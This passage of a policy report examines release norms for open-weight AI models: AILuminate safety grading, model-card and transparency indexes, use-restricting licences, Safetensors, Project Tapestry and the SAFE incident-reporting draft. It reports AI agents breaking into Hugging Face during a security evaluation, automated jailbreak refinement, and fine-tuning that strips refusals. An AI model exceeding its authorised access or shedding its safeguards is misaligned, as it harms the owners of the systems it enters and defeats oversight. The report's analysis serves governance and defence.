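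Maple and colleagues consulted industry partners and others before deciding what to publish. They withheld the attack prompts but kept the evidence available to authorised auditors, so the benchmark has its own rule for withholding test material that could help attackers. The consultation is a reasonable precaution for dangerous details, but it also gives companies some influence over how much the public learns.

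### Developers that declined

MLCommons lets developers stay out of its published results. The French and Chinese pages both name three eligible systems that are missing from the results: Grok 3 from xAI, Hunyuan-TurboS from Tencent, and a version of Llama from NVIDIA. Their providers had either prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to leave the results out.

The Chinese results were anonymous, so the promise of anonymity was evidently not enough to bring in these three. NVIDIA staff, including the first author of the v1.0 paper, helped write the benchmark, so working on a test doesn't show that a company will accept a published grade.

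A body could test an open-weight model without the developer's agreement, if the licence allows it, because it can download the weights. MLCommons would lose some goodwill and perhaps some sponsors this way, but a testing norm is weak if any developer can opt out by sending an email.

### Languages and agents

The safety benchmark began in English. *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (insideHPC, 2025) reported the addition of French in February 2025. In May, MLCommons announced a Chinese-language proof of concept and a plan to develop a Hindi version with Nasscom, India's technology trade association, according to Mammoth Times (2025). The Hindi version is still in development.

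MLCommons' main suppliers had relied on machine translation and a general knowledge of Indian culture for their Hindi prompts, so MLCommons also hired Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation, to write 1,000 prompts in each of two categories with help from social workers, psychologists and journalists. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the global team behind the standard wrote it in American English, in line with American cultural norms, and never opened it for public comment.

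These gaps affect noncommercial developers more than they affect most companies. Grading AI Singapore's SEA-LION models or MBZUAI's Jais in English would reveal little about how they behave in Southeast Asian languages or Arabic. BharatGen will have the same problem until the Hindi test is ready.

Testing for agents is less advanced. At a meeting it co-hosted in May 2025, MLCommons asked 34 organisations what tests they would want before launching an agent that could place an order or issue a refund (MLCommons, 2025). A working group is developing a standard for such tests, but there are no published grades for agents yet. An open-weight model built into an agent can therefore do things that no AILuminate grade covers.

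### What a good grade does not show

MLCommons says on its French results page that the benchmark's tests "only have negative predictive power", meaning that they can reveal problems but can't establish that a system is safe. Ghosh and colleagues add that evaluator error is large enough that a system's plausible scores can span more than one grade.

The test uses single exchanges, so it misses harm that builds up over a conversation. It also doesn't cover attacks by determined experts. In a preliminary study for v1.0, the company PRISM Eval used an automated tool to refine prompts against particular models, and the prompts' effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Ghosh and colleagues expect that an expert adapting attacks to one model would get a substantially higher rate of unsafe answers than the benchmark measures.

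AILuminate doesn't measure how much a model could help someone who already has expertise, which is its most important gap for decisions about withholding. It counts an answer as a violation whether the answer merely encourages an attack or correctly explains a difficult step. Encouragement adds little to what a trained chemist can do, but a correct explanation might add a great deal. Measuring that help would require specialists to examine the answers, or an experiment comparing what people can achieve with and without the model. Ghosh and colleagues state that the hazard categories were not meant for assessing the risk of actual harm.

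AILuminate's grading scale is also a poor way to decide whether a model is too dangerous to publish. A danger threshold should stay fixed as models change, but most AILuminate grades depend on how well the best small open models perform. If those models improve, an unchanged system can fall from Good to Fair. This does put useful pressure on developers to keep up with ordinary safety practice, though.

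MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* responds to several common objections, including that a system could get a high grade by refusing to answer anything. MLCommons accepts this is possible but believes such a system would be an outlier. Another objection is that staff from the tested companies help write the test. MLCommons replies that its directors have a legal duty to the organisation, that the process is open and that outside suppliers write the prompts. It also sees "little to no long-term incentive" to cheat. This argument is the weakest, because the incentive grows as more customers rely on the grades. The hidden prompts and private evaluator protect better against cheating.

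MLCommons can keep its test prompts hidden more easily when a model is open-weight, because it can run the model on its own machines without sending the prompts to the developer. To test a closed model, it usually has to send the prompts to the vendor's servers and trust the vendor not to keep them.

### Weights that other people modify

MLCommons grades a "system under test", which is everything that turns a prompt into an answer, with every setting fixed. Any change that affects how the system works makes it a different system, such as adding an instruction at the start of each conversation or changing the setting that controls how random the answers are.

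A developer that advertises an AILuminate grade must offer the same weights, system prompt and safety features that MLCommons tested, and must clearly label anything else as untested. If the developer breaks these rules, MLCommons can restrict its use of the AILuminate name, correct the record publicly or ban the system permanently.

Even if an open-weight developer follows these rules perfectly, anyone who trains away the model's refusals creates an untested system. The original grade remains accurate only for the original weights.

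The 2026 security benchmark doesn't address this either. All eight systems had open weights, yet Maple and colleagues assumed an attacker who could only type prompts, and they excluded changes to the weights. That assumption is reasonable for an attack on a hospital's chatbot, since the hospital controls the weights, but it is wrong for someone who downloads the weights to do harm, because that person has easier options than writing a clever prompt.

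MLCommons could add a second test, in which it tries to remove a model's safeguards and then grades the modified version, as OpenAI did with its own tests for gpt-oss. This would usefully show how much work the removal took, but the grade itself would probably be less informative. Without refusals, most models would answer most of the prompts and be graded Poor, whether or not their answers would help a criminal. A test of modified weights should therefore measure the model's capabilities, which AILuminate was not designed to do.

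### Running the test, and who asks for it

A small university team can run at least part of the benchmark today. MLCommons offers four versions.

| Version | Prompts | Evaluator | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | A tenth of the practice set | Llama Guard, an open model from Meta | Free and offline |
| Offline practice | The full practice set | An open model such as Llama Guard | Prompts on request |
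| Online practice | About half of the full set, chosen at random | MLCommons' private evaluator | Through MLCommons |
| Official | The 12,000 hidden prompts | MLCommons' private evaluator | By arrangement with MLCommons |

The software is open source. Generating and judging 1,200 short answers for the demo, or 12,000 for the full practice set, takes very little computing compared with training a model. A group that could afford to build OLMo or Apertus could afford to run the benchmark. It would need a chat version of its model, because AILuminate is for chatbots. AILuminate does not suit research models such as EleutherAI's Pythia, which were not meant to chat.

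The official test is harder to budget for because MLCommons gives no price in its FAQ. In February, MLCommons (2026) announced the AILuminate Global Assurance Program, backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. The plan includes a testing service for developers to use before release and a simple risk label for buyers, but the announcement doesn't list prices either. A free official test would remove one reason for universities not to take part.

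Only MLCommons has the hidden prompts used for official grades, so a developer can't look for a more lenient official grader. But it can use the practice tests to predict its grade, then decide not to take the official test. MLCommons forbids developers from publishing results from online practice tests under its name, so bad practice results will usually stay private. Because official grading is voluntary, the official grades are likely to overstate how well models as a whole would do.

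No known law, major buyer or model hub requires an AILuminate grade. MLCommons invites organisations to start using the grades when they assess vendors, but it doesn't name any that require one. The main official frameworks allow the use of the benchmark but don't require it. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, sets out procedures but doesn't specify which measurements a developer must make. The US government's AI Risk Management Framework doesn't mention AILuminate, though MLCommons considers the benchmark consistent with it. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists it as one option among many.

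MLCommons describes a grade of "Good" as the minimum acceptable level for a general-purpose chatbot, so a funder or hosting site could adopt it as a standard. A funder could ask every grantee to test the bare model and publish the grade with the benchmark's version number. The funder could start with the demo, because other people can rerun it on the published weights. However, the demo's prompts are public, so a developer could train on them. A funder that relied on the results would eventually need some official tests as a check.

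## Whether open developers follow shared practices when they release

Most developers of popular open-weight models publish a licence and a model card with the weights. Their other release practices have little in common. Noncommercial developers disclose the most about how they built their models, while the best-documented safety tests come from a few companies.

### Licences and model cards

Developers agree most about licences. Five of the ten most used models in Mozilla's 2026 report have licences approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), according to the OSI's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026). The OSI takes this as a sign that developers want to meet the community's expectations. It also points out that an approved licence doesn't make a model open source AI under the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), which also requires training code and data information.

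*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined a much larger group, the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026.

| What the developer supplied | Share of the 500 models |
|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 99.6% |
| A named licence | 85.0% |
| Some safety information | 75.2% |
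| A permissive open source licence | 61.4% |
| A policy on acceptable uses | 21.2% |

The figure for safety information reflects a loose standard, because Chae and colleagues searched the cards for keywords from a US government list of AI risks, so a card could count without reporting any tests. Many safety sections contained only a general warning that the model might produce harmful content. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 model cards and found that more than 90% covered the technical categories, but often fewer than half covered the categories most important for safety.

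How much safety information a model card contained depended mainly on which developer wrote it. Meta and Google tended to cover more risks and Alibaba's Qwen team fewer, so each company seems to follow its own style. A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation, which suggests that users are not pressing the developers of popular models for better documentation.

Mozilla reports that 31% of buyers prioritise licensing terms and 26% prioritise ownership, which may explain why licences are more uniform than safety documentation. These figures come from a survey of more than 950 developers, or 1,494 according to Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*. The respondents build products with models, so the survey doesn't show what a model's developer does before release.

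### How many developers a norm would have to reach

The Open Source Initiative reports that Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, but that about 200 of them account for nearly half of all downloads. Far fewer than 200 developers probably made those models, since large developers publish many each. For example, 96 of the 500 models that Chae and colleagues examined were Qwen models.

A body proposing a disclosure or testing norm could plausibly contact every developer with a model in the top 200, since the Agentic AI Foundation recruited 305 member organisations in a year. If all those developers agreed, the norm would cover nearly half of downloads but leave out almost every developer on the site.

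Scientists' choices are similarly concentrated. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million research articles for evidence of which language models the researchers had used. Among 2026 papers that used a single model family, 44% used an open-weight one. Qwen accounted for half of those and Llama for about a fifth. Models from outside seven large company families, including all academic models, made up only 16%.

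Researchers mostly pick models that come without training data and code, though they have more reason than most people to want both. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes users will reward full disclosure. Dunivin attributes the growth in open-weight use partly to the availability of good Chinese models, and warns against reading it as a turn towards open science.

Download counts measure how widely a model has spread but not how dangerous it is, and a download of an old, small model counts the same as a download of a new, powerful one. They don't identify which developers need to follow a norm of withholding models, because the norm has to cover whoever would publish first, however obscure that developer is.

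### What companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded thirteen companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their flagship models and how they manage them. A company earns one point for each indicator it satisfies. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond.

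The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. Some of that fall reflects a harder test, with 55 new indicators and several others that Wan and colleagues had made stricter. But some companies also stopped publishing information they had published before.

Five of the thirteen flagships were open-weight models. The table shows the share of indicators each company satisfied in four areas, and the average for the eight companies with closed flagships.

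| Company and model | How it acquired training data | Risks | Measures to reduce risks | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 92% | 60% | 60% | 71% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 33% | 20% | 0% | 29% |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 17% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 17% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of eight closed developers | 18% | 28% | 40% | 45% |

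In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), open-weight developers scored higher on average than closed ones because of IBM and AI21 Labs. Those two averaged 81 points overall, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are much more influential, averaged 30. Closed developers did better than open ones on measures to reduce risks, even with IBM included.

Only IBM released the code needed to train its model. The OSAID requires that code, so the other four open-weight flagship models would fail the definition on this point alone.

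Of the columns in the index, the last comes closest to measuring incident reporting. It covers, among other things, how a company handles reports of misuse and security incidents. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba earned a point in it.

IBM and Meta co-founded the AI Alliance, yet IBM got the highest score in the index's history and Meta finished in the bottom half. Two companies are too few to show whether membership makes a difference, but the Alliance has evidently not brought its founders to a common level of disclosure. The Frontier Model Forum has not produced unusual openness either. The five Forum members that Wan and colleagues scored all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues attribute this to companies wanting to avoid a bad score but having little reason to seek a very good one.

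Companies have also become less willing to submit reports to the index. In 2024, 74% of the companies that the researchers contacted agreed to submit one, but only 30% did in 2025. NVIDIA declined and Z.ai did not reply. Wan and colleagues scored six companies without their help, using public documents. A body that relied on its members' own reports would have lacked data on those companies.

### Ten releases compared

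The European Open Source AI Index, hosted by researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands, includes the nonprofits and universities that the transparency index leaves out. Its fourteen criteria cover a system's data, weights, code, documentation, access and licences, but not safety testing.

The table compares ten releases by their place among the 123 systems in the European Open Source AI Index on 27 August 2026, and by whether the developer had published a frontier safety policy of the kind the Seoul signatories promised. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists twelve developers that had published such a policy by April 2026.

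| Release | Type of developer | Place in the openness index | On the list of safety policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B (Swiss consortium) | Noncommercial | 2 | No |
| OLMo 3 32B (Ai2) | Noncommercial | 4 | No |
| K2-V2 (LLM360, MBZUAI) | Noncommercial | 13 | No |
| Llama Nemotron (NVIDIA) | Company | 38 | Yes |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Company | 61 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Company | 74 | No |
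| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | Company | 82 | No |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | Company | 88 | No |
| Mistral Large 3 | Company | 96 | No |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Company | 114 | No |

These are a few hand-picked, prominent releases, not a survey. Small differences in rank mean little, because long stretches of the index are in reverse alphabetical order, which suggests many systems are tied.

The gap between the two kinds of developer is still large. Four of the six noncommercial developers introduced earlier have a model in the top eight: Apertus, OLMo, LLM360's Amber and EleutherAI's Pythia. No system from BharatGen or AI Singapore appears in the index. MBZUAI's Jais ranks only 109th, so a university's involvement doesn't guarantee disclosure.

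None of the groups that disclosed the most about their models is on the list of companies with safety policies. That list was drawn from the largest AI companies' published commitments, so a noncommercial developer could have its own release policy without appearing there. But nothing in this comparison suggests that developers who are open about their data and code also tend to publish a danger threshold.

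NVIDIA did better than might be expected, given that it built Llama Nemotron on Meta's Llama 3.3, which ranks 112th. A company can evidently document its own work well even when it can't fully describe how the underlying model was trained. This matters for a disclosure norm because many developers build on another developer's weights.

The European Open Source AI Index has had some influence on what companies call their models. A developer's claim to be open is one reason the index includes a system, and the index reports that it got Mistral and others to say "open weights" instead of "open source". The new term is more honest, but adopting it didn't require Mistral to publish anything new. The index judged that Mistral's next family of models, released in December 2025, "fails to set a new standard for openness". If a definition governs only the use of a label, developers can easily comply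 by dropping the label.

### Safety tests before release

Developers report much less about their models' risks than about their capabilities. Wan and colleagues found that twelve of the thirteen companies in the transparency index published evaluations of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Two of the four, IBM and AI21 Labs, had open-weight flagship models. Only IBM gave outsiders what they would need to repeat its risk tests. Companies have commercial reasons to advertise a model's abilities, but publishing its risks could help someone sue them.

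Developers test modified weights even less often. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models contained no tests of deliberate tampering. As far as they knew, only OpenAI had reported adversarially fine-tuning such a model, gpt-oss, before release. Their examples come mostly from 2025, so they don't show what developers did for the strongest models of late 2026.

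Casper and colleagues estimate that even a tampering attack needing thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a university that can train a 70-billion-parameter model can afford to run a simple tampering test. A thorough assessment is harder because a defence that survives one attack can fail against another with different data or settings, and there is no standard set of attacks. A shared test suite from a body such as MLCommons would save developers the work of designing their own and make the results comparable.

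Even a well-designed test is of little use until the developer decides which attackers it is worried about. Zhang's paper, a master's project at Tsinghua University, is about this decision. A model might be useless to a novice but save a trained biologist months of work. An attacker who makes a hundred attempts will also succeed more often than one who gives up after five, and nobody can limit how many attempts a person makes when running the model at home.

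Zhang collected every description from the twelve published policies of the people who might misuse a model for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The descriptions varied widely. Magic, a coding startup, imagined an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Microsoft referred to "low-skilled" and "medium-skilled" actors. Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA described no particular attacker for either kind of misuse.

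According to Zhang, major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely published nothing of this kind, although they have the least control over what happens after release. Zhang proposes that developers describe an attacker's skill, knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time before they begin testing, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. This would add fairly little to a testing norm, and it would make it harder for a developer to choose a description of the attacker that suits the results.

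The policies are only indirect evidence of what developers consider before publishing. A company may analyze likely attackers in detail internally, or may ignore the analysis in its policy. The gpt-oss release offers more direct evidence because OpenAI published its assessment. On a test of practical biology knowledge, the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model o3. DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, whose weights were already public, performed about as well. Zhang reports that OpenAI concluded the release could still add some new biological capability, but the company went ahead.

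There is much less evidence about how noncommercial developers test their models than about what they disclose. Neither the transparency index nor the list of safety policies includes them. MLCommons gave an early OLMo model its lowest grade, but it tested the model after release, so the grade does not show what Ai2 had checked beforehand. Apertus and OLMo are also far less capable than the strongest open models, so their developers may reasonably spend less on testing for catastrophic misuse.

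Low revenue may also keep companies from following shared practices, because a developer that earns little from a model has less to spend on specialists who can test it. Open models account for about 20% of AI use by volume of text but only 4% of revenue, according to the Open Source Initiative. Mozilla's summary puts their share of use at roughly a third, which would make the gap wider.

### Thresholds for not releasing

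Seven of the thirteen companies in the transparency index disclosed risk thresholds, meaning the levels of risk at which they would add safeguards or decline to release a model. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. Wan and colleagues gave the point for publishing any thresholds, so the seven may set them at different levels and respond differently when a model crosses one.

Zhang notes that British and American government bodies have recognised withholding weights as one of the strongest safeguards, but that no clear procedure exists for deciding when to use it. If only one developer withheld its weights, it would also bear the commercial cost while its rivals kept releasing theirs.

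There is some sign that a company will withhold a risky model's weights even if no shared practice requires it. In a passage about Meta's release plans, *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by consensusdrift, quotes an assessment that a model had reached a "high risk" threshold before mitigation and "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". If Meta kept those weights private, it would be following its own safety policy. That would not show that Meta expected other developers to do the same, or that any open-source body had influenced it.

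### Common practice without a common rule

Developers can behave alike without following a shared norm. EleutherAI and Ai2 were publishing their data and code before the OSAID existed, so it can't have caused them to start. They did so for their own reasons, having built Pythia and OLMo for research that depends on seeing the training data.

IBM may have scored highly more because its customers encouraged disclosure than because it belongs to any open-source body. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to other businesses, including all of the top three, were much more transparent than the rest.

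Comparing the same developers over time, as King and Lenox did with chemical companies, is more informative. The European Open Source AI Index allows a rough version of this. In July 2025, it ranked Z.ai's GLM 42nd and Alibaba's Qwen 53rd of 98 text models. By August 2026, newer versions of GLM ranked 88th of 123 systems and Qwen ranked 118th. Part of the change comes from new entries and revised scores. Some models moved a long way without any new release, such as OpenMoE, which rose from 67th to 36th. Still, there is no sign that Alibaba or Z.ai has moved towards the OSAID since the Initiative published it.

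Developers citing a body's standard when they release a model would be a clearer sign of influence, but neither the transparency index nor the European index records whether they cite the OSAID, the MOF or an AILuminate grade. The standards have, however, influenced how the indexes grade developers. The European index checks for licences that the Open Source Initiative has approved, and Wan and colleagues say the OSAID helped shape their indicators on whether outsiders can reproduce a company's tests. A body's definition can therefore affect a developer's public score even if the developer has never endorsed that definition.

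A developer may have run a test even if no report of it can be found. After companies saw their first results in the transparency index, they corrected or clarified about nineteen indicators each, and their scores rose by an average of almost ten points. Published information is also easy to overlook. When Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search the same sources as their researchers, it found material the researchers had missed on about thirteen indicators per company, though it also missed material on about eight. Developers may also keep a test private because the details would help an attacker.

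A published result can also overstate a model's ability. None of the thirteen companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used, so a model may have done well partly because it was trained on the questions. When a result is missing, a standard release form could at least show whether the developer ran the test, even if the developer keeps the result private.

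## Attempts to set common rules for open releases

Since 2022, developers and their associations have tried several times to set common rules for open releases. The most successful attempt produced a safe file format for weights. Licences that forbid harmful uses spread quickly and then became less popular. Advice about when to publish a model has had little visible effect.

### Licences that forbid harmful uses

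BigScience, a research collaboration of more than a thousand people coordinated by Hugging Face, built the model BLOOM. The participants wanted anyone to be able to download it but worried about how some people would use it. In 2022 they released it under a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL), which lets people run, modify and share a model but forbids certain uses.

BLOOM's licence lists thirteen forbidden uses. Some, such as exploiting children, are illegal almost everywhere, but other bans go further than most laws. Users may not interpret medical results with the model, generate information for courts or immigration authorities, or publish its text without saying that a machine wrote it. In 2023, BigCode, a project led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, wrote its own version of the licence for the StarCoder programming models. That version also forbids making malware. Under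 both licences, anyone who shares a modified model must pass on the same restrictions.

*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption for Responsible Licensing of AI* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) counted roughly 40,000 software and model repositories with licences that restrict how the work may be used, as of the end of 2023. Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, came out under a related licence in August 2022, and people who published customised versions of it had to keep the restrictions, so the count doesn't show how many developers had considered the restrictions and agreed with them.

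Anyone can check whether a modified model still carries the restrictions, because its licence is on its download page, but compliance is patchy. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licences as models moved into software projects. In 35.5% of cases, the project replaced restrictive terms with a permissive licence. That figure covers all restrictive licences, not only RAILs.

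Forbidden uses are much harder to detect. Stable Diffusion's licence reserves the developer's right to restrict misuse remotely, but the developer has no practical way to reach a copy on somebody else's computer. No developer is known to have enforced one of these restrictions in court.

Several developers have since moved to permissive licences. DeepSeek's earlier models came with a list of forbidden uses similar to BLOOM's, but it released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a short software licence with no such list. In 2023, Ai2 introduced its own ImpACT licences, which sorted models and datasets by risk and put tighter limits on sharing the riskier ones. It published its Dolma training dataset under the medium-risk licence, then switched to a permissive one in April 2024.

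Developers have mostly practical reasons to avoid restricting how their models are used. A company that combines three models with three lists of forbidden uses has to check its product against all three, and McDuff and colleagues called for standard clauses partly because the variety confuses users. A model with such restrictions also doesn't count as open source, so its developer can lose the exemption in the EU's AI Act. The restrictions are also very hard to enforce. Among the popular models that Chae and colleagues examined in January 2026, permissive licences were about three times as common as acceptable-use policies.

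### Partnership on AI's guidance

Partnership on AI is a nonprofit that large technology companies founded in 2016. Its members now also include universities and civil society groups. In October 2023 it published *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other people build on. The guidance gives developers different advice depending on how capable a model is and how they plan to release it.

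For most general-purpose models, the Partnership accepted open release and asked developers to test for risks, document the model for people building on it and take part in incident reporting. Its more cautious advice for frontier models amounted to a mild norm of withholding. It said developers should start with staged rollouts and restricted access, and consider open release only once they could show that their safeguards were adequate.

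However, the Partnership defined a frontier model as one that significantly advances on the current state of the art. An open-weight model three months behind the best closed ones would not obviously qualify, no matter how dangerous it was. The cautious advice could therefore exclude nearly every open release so far.

Outsiders can easily see whether a developer has published a model's weights, but they could disagree about whether it was a frontier model. The Partnership also did not ask anyone to sign the guidance. By contrast, its February 2023 framework on synthetic media listed supporters, including OpenAI, TikTok and the BBC, who were to publish case studies of how they applied it, so readers had something to check.

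The Partnership's next major work on open models was a workshop with GitHub in April 2024. The resulting report, *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, came out in July 2024 and covered in more detail what hosting sites, application developers and companies that adapt models can do. That month Meta, one of the Partnership's founders, announced Llama 3.1 405B and published its weights on the day of the announcement.

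### Safetensors

Safetensors is a file format for model weights that Hugging Face introduced in 2022. Developers had usually stored weights in pickle, a Python format that can hold instructions as well as data. Opening a stranger's pickle file could therefore run code that, for example, stole passwords.

A Safetensors file can't run code when it is loaded because it contains only numbers and a description of them. The first eight bytes give the length of a header, which lists each block of weights with its name, number format, dimensions and position in the file. The weights follow, and the software copies them into memory without executing anything.

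Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, paid the security firm Trail of Bits to audit the Safetensors code. The audit, published in 2023, found no critical flaw that would let an attacker run a program. It found gaps in the checks on files, which Hugging Face then fixed. In November 2023 Hugging Face made Safetensors the default format for saving models in Transformers, its widely used software library. Many developers switched by updating their software.

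PyTorch later addressed the same danger in its own software. Since January 2025, its loading function has by default blocked pickle files that try to do more than load weights. According to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, Hugging Face has also offered Safetensors to the PyTorch Foundation, which would bring the format under the Linux Foundation.

Safetensors files often load faster than pickle files, so developers had a reason to use the format even if they didn't care about security. Nobody had to sign a pledge or accept a penalty. Users can spot a pickle file from its name, and hosting sites can scan for dangerous ones. But the format protects only the person who opens the file, and doesn't make a model that could help someone make a weapon any less dangerous.

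### Project Tapestry

The AI Alliance launched Project Tapestry in April 2026 so that organisations in different countries could train a model together and then adapt it separately. Yann LeCun became its chief science adviser. Tapestry is the only one of these attempts in which a body would help to build and publish models, so the Alliance would eventually need a release rule for them.

Christopher Nguyen, whose company Aitomatic is helping to design the system, calls it "N+1", meaning one shared base model plus many local ones. Each participating site continues training the base model on its own data, which stays at the site, and sends only the changed weights back to a central core.

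Suppose the base model has weights *W*, and site *i* ends a round of training with weights *W*ᵢ. In the simplest version of this method, the core combines the changes as

*W*′ = *W* + Σ *a*ᵢ(*W*ᵢ − *W*),

where *a*ᵢ is the share of influence given to site *i* and the shares add up to 1. The core then sends the new weights *W*′ to every site, and the next round begins. Each site can also keep a version for itself and fine-tune it for local languages, laws or industries.

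Under this arrangement, one site's bad update can affect everybody's model, so the architects want to do more than average the updates. Dean Wampler of IBM and the AI Alliance proposed that reviewers examine each contribution, as maintainers do with changes to open source software, and that the project keep a history so it can reverse individual updates.

#### The Paris workshop

The AI Alliance held the first planning workshop in Paris on 7 and 8 May 2026, with about 30 researchers and partners. *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (AI Alliance, 2026) lists 46 attendees, including those who joined online. Among them are people from BharatGen, MBZUAI, AI Singapore, EleutherAI and EPFL, one of the universities behind Apertus. Ai2 is the only one of the six noncommercial developers not on the list.

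The list also includes Jie Tang of GLM, Z.ai's model family, and staff from NVIDIA, AMD and ServiceNow. So the AI Alliance can gather most of the noncommercial developers and at least one person connected to a leading Chinese open-weight model. But they came to discuss building a model, which offers each of them computing power, data or expertise they lack. They would gain much less from a meeting about delaying their own releases.

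Fewer organisations have joined the work itself. The consortium that produced the first result consisted of BharatGen, Monash University, Stony Brook University, Aitomatic and Flower Labs, which makes software for distributed training. BharatGen, which agreed in June to anchor India's part in the project, was the only one of the six noncommercial developers to take part.

#### Milestone Zero

The first result, Milestone Zero, came on 1 September. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) reports that four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained and tuned shared models while exchanging only weights. When one site lost its connection, the others continued from the latest update they had.

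Some of the results were less encouraging. Halving the number of times the sites merged their weights made the result about a third worse, with total training held constant. The Indian site, which had more computing and network capacity than the Australian one, finished its data first and merged only a couple of its partner's updates. A shared model could therefore reflect mainly the best-equipped partners, which would defeat much of its purpose.

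In the clearest failure, further training on culturally specific material changed how a model answered surveys about values but didn't significantly change its behavior in open-ended use. A safety test made up of direct questions could mislead in the same way.

The next stage, planned for September to November, was to involve more sites and turn a first draft of data requirements into a framework that partners could sign. Contributors would state where their data came from, who owned it, what licence it had and whether it contained personal information. The project has a direct use for this disclosure norm because partners can't safely train on one another's data without knowing these details.

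#### Who would decide on a release

Tapestry has not published a rule on who decides when a jointly trained model is ready to release. At the launch, the AI Alliance said a board of representatives from the major contributing organisations would govern the project and its charity would host the models. The board is therefore the most likely body to decide when to release the base model, while each partner would decide on its own version. In September the project was still setting up its initial governance.

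The design would make it hard to hold a model back. Every site needs a copy of the base model to train it, so partners in several countries would have the weights before the board considered a public release. They could sign a contract not to publish the weights. But Nguyen's central principle is "anti-capture", meaning nobody can take the model away from a participant who helped build it, and he wants the architecture itself to guarantee this. To control who had the weights, the board would have to decide before a training run or before sending out a particular update.

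The roadmap also has no safety threshold. Progress to each stage depends on technical results, partners' commitments, computing power, data and funding. The project has time to add a threshold, since it plans a small base model by the end of 2026 and a frontier-scale effort no earlier than summer 2027.

AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* describes a provisional working group on evaluation and certification, which would be the most natural place to set a threshold. The group is meant to define the evidence that participants must produce before the project accepts claims about a model's capability or safety. It could require a test of the base model after each merge and before each release. As described, though, it would not decide whether to publish a model.

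### The Open Secure AI Alliance and SAFE

On 27 July 2026, NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which is separate from the AI Alliance, to develop open tools for securing AI systems. OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face during a security evaluation. NVIDIA reported that closed AI tools had blocked Hugging Face's investigation because they could not distinguish attackers from defenders. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 actions.

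The Open Secure AI Alliance began with the 37 organisations listed in the Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) and had more than 120 members a week later. EleutherAI joined after the launch and is the only one of the six noncommercial developers on NVIDIA's longer list. Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI are members, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not. Google, Meta, Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba are also missing from NVIDIA's list.

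Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had stayed out because he worried about people turning open-weight models into weapons, The Stack reported. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all models. The Open Secure AI Alliance calls for strong safeguards and rigorous evaluation but sets no condition for publishing weights. Its launch announcement praises SpaceXAI's intention to publish the weights of its Grok models, treating a planned release as a contribution.

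#### What SAFE would require

On 4 August the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft of its proposed rule, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a system for reporting security incidents that involve AI. People from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat helped write the draft.

Members would report an incident if an AI system broke into someone else's system, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected it had no permission. They would also report some near misses. Under the draft, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). An incident would be reportable even if the agent believed it was in a simulation.

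Axios and Cybersecurity Dive describe these deadlines:

| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies affected organisations, and customers within 72 hours of a credible data exposure |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, where legal and security constraints allow |
| 90 days | Gives an update on the fixes |

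Members would keep the prompts, logs, tool calls and permissions from the incident. SAFE would look for failures that recur across reports and recommend ways to prevent them, such as blocking an agent's internet access unless someone has specifically allowed it. It could also publish ready-made tests and detection rules. Government agencies could observe but not control the work.

#### How well it suits open weights

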